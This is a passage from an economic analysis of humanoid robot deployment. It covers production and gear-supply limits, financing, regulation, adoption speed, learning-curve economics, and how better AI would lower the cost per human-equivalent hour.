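| Binder | About $0.70 for hardware, but $7 would do | About 1 year, for physical output | AI and robots can do all industrial work |
| RethinkX | $1 in 2035, ten cents in 2045 | About 1 year, for cumulative robots | Learning as fast as for batteries, or robots building robots |

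Binder discussed his work on a Forethought podcast episode, Fin Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). Someone who reposted the episode on an online forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal "very little about its likelihood". That seems right, because his tables are good evidence that materials and machinery wouldn't prevent yearly doubling but contain no information about when a robot will be able to repair a conveyor or wire a building.

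### Factories, parts and money

Even with unlimited demand, makers need time to build factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that construction takes at least six to nine months in China and more than two years in most Western countries, although converting an existing American car plant can take as little as six months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff. This would be a large project, though much smaller than the existing car industry.

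Gears are the tighter limit. Denain and Rivière expect current expansion plans to provide enough gears for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030. Bank of America's figure of 1.2 million looks feasible at that capacity, while Roland Berger's optimistic 3 million would use all of it, even at the top of the range. But the estimate is for a fairly simple robot, and dexterous hands could triple the number of gears each one needs.

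Suppliers are responding quickly. Wallstreetcn reports that the Chinese gear maker Leaderdrive could produce 50,000 harmonic gears a month in early 2026 and plans to reach 100,000 to 120,000 by the end of the year. At about 12 gears per humanoid, 120,000 a month would be enough for 120,000 robots a year. Another supplier, Leadshine, expects its shipments of robot joint motors to rise from 120,000 to around a million in one year.

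Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if robots suddenly became far more useful at the end of 2027. They think makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 and might reach 5 to 10 million. Making more than 15 million a year would take unusual luck. These figures assume that people still run the factories. Capable AI managers and robot builders could shorten the schedule, but only after the first large batches of robots were at work.

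Financing is harder for individual makers than for the industry. Black points out that Agility's early customers will pay $100,000 a year for a robot, less than the $125,000 cost of the previous model's parts. Because the parts should last for years, Agility doesn't necessarily lose money on each robot, but it has to pay for the parts before it collects the fees. At $150,000 each, building 10,000 Digit 5s for subscribers would tie up $1.5 billion, more than three times what Agility raised in its merger. Across the industry, ten million robots a year at $25,000 each would cost $250 billion, a tenth of what the world spends annually on new vehicles. Investors could finance that if the robots reliably paid for themselves.

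### Approval and reorganisation

Safety rules could delay the deployment of robots that are already cheap enough. International standards for humanoids are still years away, and Roland Berger estimates that software, regulation and supply chains, as a group, are three to five years behind the hardware.

Companies also adopt profitable machines slowly. In *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), the economist Edwin Mansfield followed 12 innovations in American coal, steel, brewing and railways. Most took more than ten years to spread to all the major firms. Adoption was faster when the equipment was more profitable and needed less investment. Humanoid subscriptions should help by reducing the investment needed, because a customer can try one robot for a few months without buying it or rebuilding the site.

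Driverless taxis are a more recent case. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an interview in Asterisk, points out that Waymo has working technology but will still need years to make most taxis driverless, because factories and regulatory approval take time. Industrial arms have spread slowly too. Denain and Rivière estimate that annual production of these arms takes eight years to double at the recent trend.

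RethinkX gives the faster example of horses, which accounted for most road travel at first and almost none of it 15 years later. Binder argues that AI workers will spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, since a company can give them tasks without learning a new technology. He also argues that regulation would mostly move production elsewhere, because a state or country that allowed the robots would become much richer. He thinks a few years of delay hardly matter when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

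For forecasts of 2030 or 2035, however, a few years matter a lot. If a robot becomes worth buying for warehouses in 2029 and companies take ten years to adopt it, people will still do most of that work in 2032, whatever the robot costs per hour. Binder's comparison with skilled labourers also applies only to robots that need little training or supervision. A humanoid that takes half a year to tune at each site will spread more like ordinary machinery.

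### Low prices need sales, and sales need useful robots

Makers need large sales to lower their costs, but most companies will buy robots only once they are cheap and capable enough. For now, universities, entertainers and governments keep production growing by buying robots even though the robots save them no labour. Because the industry is still small, these purchases are enough to lower costs.

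After 2030, each doubling of cumulative production will need many more customers. Suppose makers have built 2.4 million robots by the end of 2030. To raise that total tenfold, they would have to sell nearly 22 million more. If each robot did the work of one person, that would be 12 times the labour used in all of American warehousing. At a 10% learning rate, those sales would make the hardware about 30% cheaper, which would lower the $25,000 robot's hourly cost from $12.64 to about $11.40. Moving totes alone can't provide enough customers, and the cost reduction is too small to attract many new ones. To reach those sales, the robots would have to do more kinds of work, or households would have to buy them.

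A second loop could have a larger effect. Data from working robots improve the software, which makes the robots useful to more customers. Raising the $25,000 robot's output from 60% to 80% of a person's would lower its hourly cost to $9.48, a saving more than twice that from a tenfold increase in production. But this loop depends on the robots doing useful work. Robots that dance at shopping centres add to cumulative production but provide little data for improving how robots handle parcels.

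Average prices may rise while the loops are working. Morgan Stanley expects the average price of a Chinese humanoid to fall 15% in 2026, then rise 5% in 2027 and 2% in 2028, according to Wallstreetcn. It also expects full-sized robots to grow from about 30% of shipments to about 70% over that period. Even with a higher average price per robot, buyers might pay less per hour of useful work.

Trade barriers weaken both loops by splitting the market. Black reports that the US Federal Communications Commission has added Chinese robots to its list of banned imports. An American warehouse running two shifts would accept a robot that costs up to $23.90 per human-equivalent hour. The hypothetical $25,000 robot falls well below that limit, but Digit 5 would cost about $45 under the same conditions. If the ban keeps out robots at Chinese prices, buyers in one of the markets with the most to save will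 have to wait for American makers to cut costs, and Chinese makers will lose customers who could have supported larger factories.

### What faster progress in AI would change

Better AI affects each part of the hourly cost formula differently.

| Term | Effect of better AI | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Relative output, q | Large: fewer errors, quicker movements, more kinds of work | Motor power and safe speeds near people |
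| Supervision, S | Large: fewer calls for help | Some physical help on site |
| Availability, a | Moderate: robots recover from more stoppages | Charging and broken parts |
| Robot and installation, A | Moderate: less engineering per site, simpler hardware | Metals, magnets and factory capacity |
| Maintenance and software, M | Small for repairs, uncertain for software | Worn hands, gears and batteries |
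| Scheduled hours, H | Small: robots can fill gaps with other tasks | The site's opening hours and demand |
| Electricity, E | Almost none | Energy needed to lift and walk |

Running the AI could be a significant cost. Todd estimates that it might initially add as much as $10 an hour, based on the price of OpenAI's o1 model. If efficiency improves threefold a year, as he assumes, that falls to about $1.10 after two years and less than two cents after six. A computer inside the robot replaces the hourly charge with a one-off hardware cost, but limits how large a model the robot can run.

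Better software can also let robots use cheaper hardware. Denain and Rivière mention that Physical Intelligence has achieved high precision with simple grippers. A robot that can do a job without dexterous hands costs less to build and repair, so better AI can lower A and M even if no part becomes cheaper.

Suppose AI became good enough that the $25,000 robot matched a person's output and needed no supervision, while its price, repairs, life and availability stayed the same:

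cost per human-equivalent hour = ($8,333 + $5,000 + $255) / (4,000 × 0.85) ≈ $4.00

That is less than a third of the original $12.64 and low enough for every American and German workplace in the table, but still four times RethinkX's figure for 2035. With equally good software, Digit 5 at its advertised price would cost about $24 an hour, almost exactly the most a two-shift American warehouse would pay. A sudden advance in AI could therefore make cheap humanoids worth buying across much of the rich world within months, but the number at work would still depend on how many factories could make.

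The human wages that robot costs are compared with could also change. If AI replaced many office workers, some of them would look for physical work, which could lower wages there and make robots less attractive. Binder expects that an investment boom might have the opposite effect at first, because companies would compete for construction and factory workers while building automated plants. Some of the new machines would also take other forms. Binder thinks the humanoid form is probably not the most efficient way to automate physical work, and argues that for deliveries, for example, a self-driving van is a better investment than a humanoid to drive an ordinary one.
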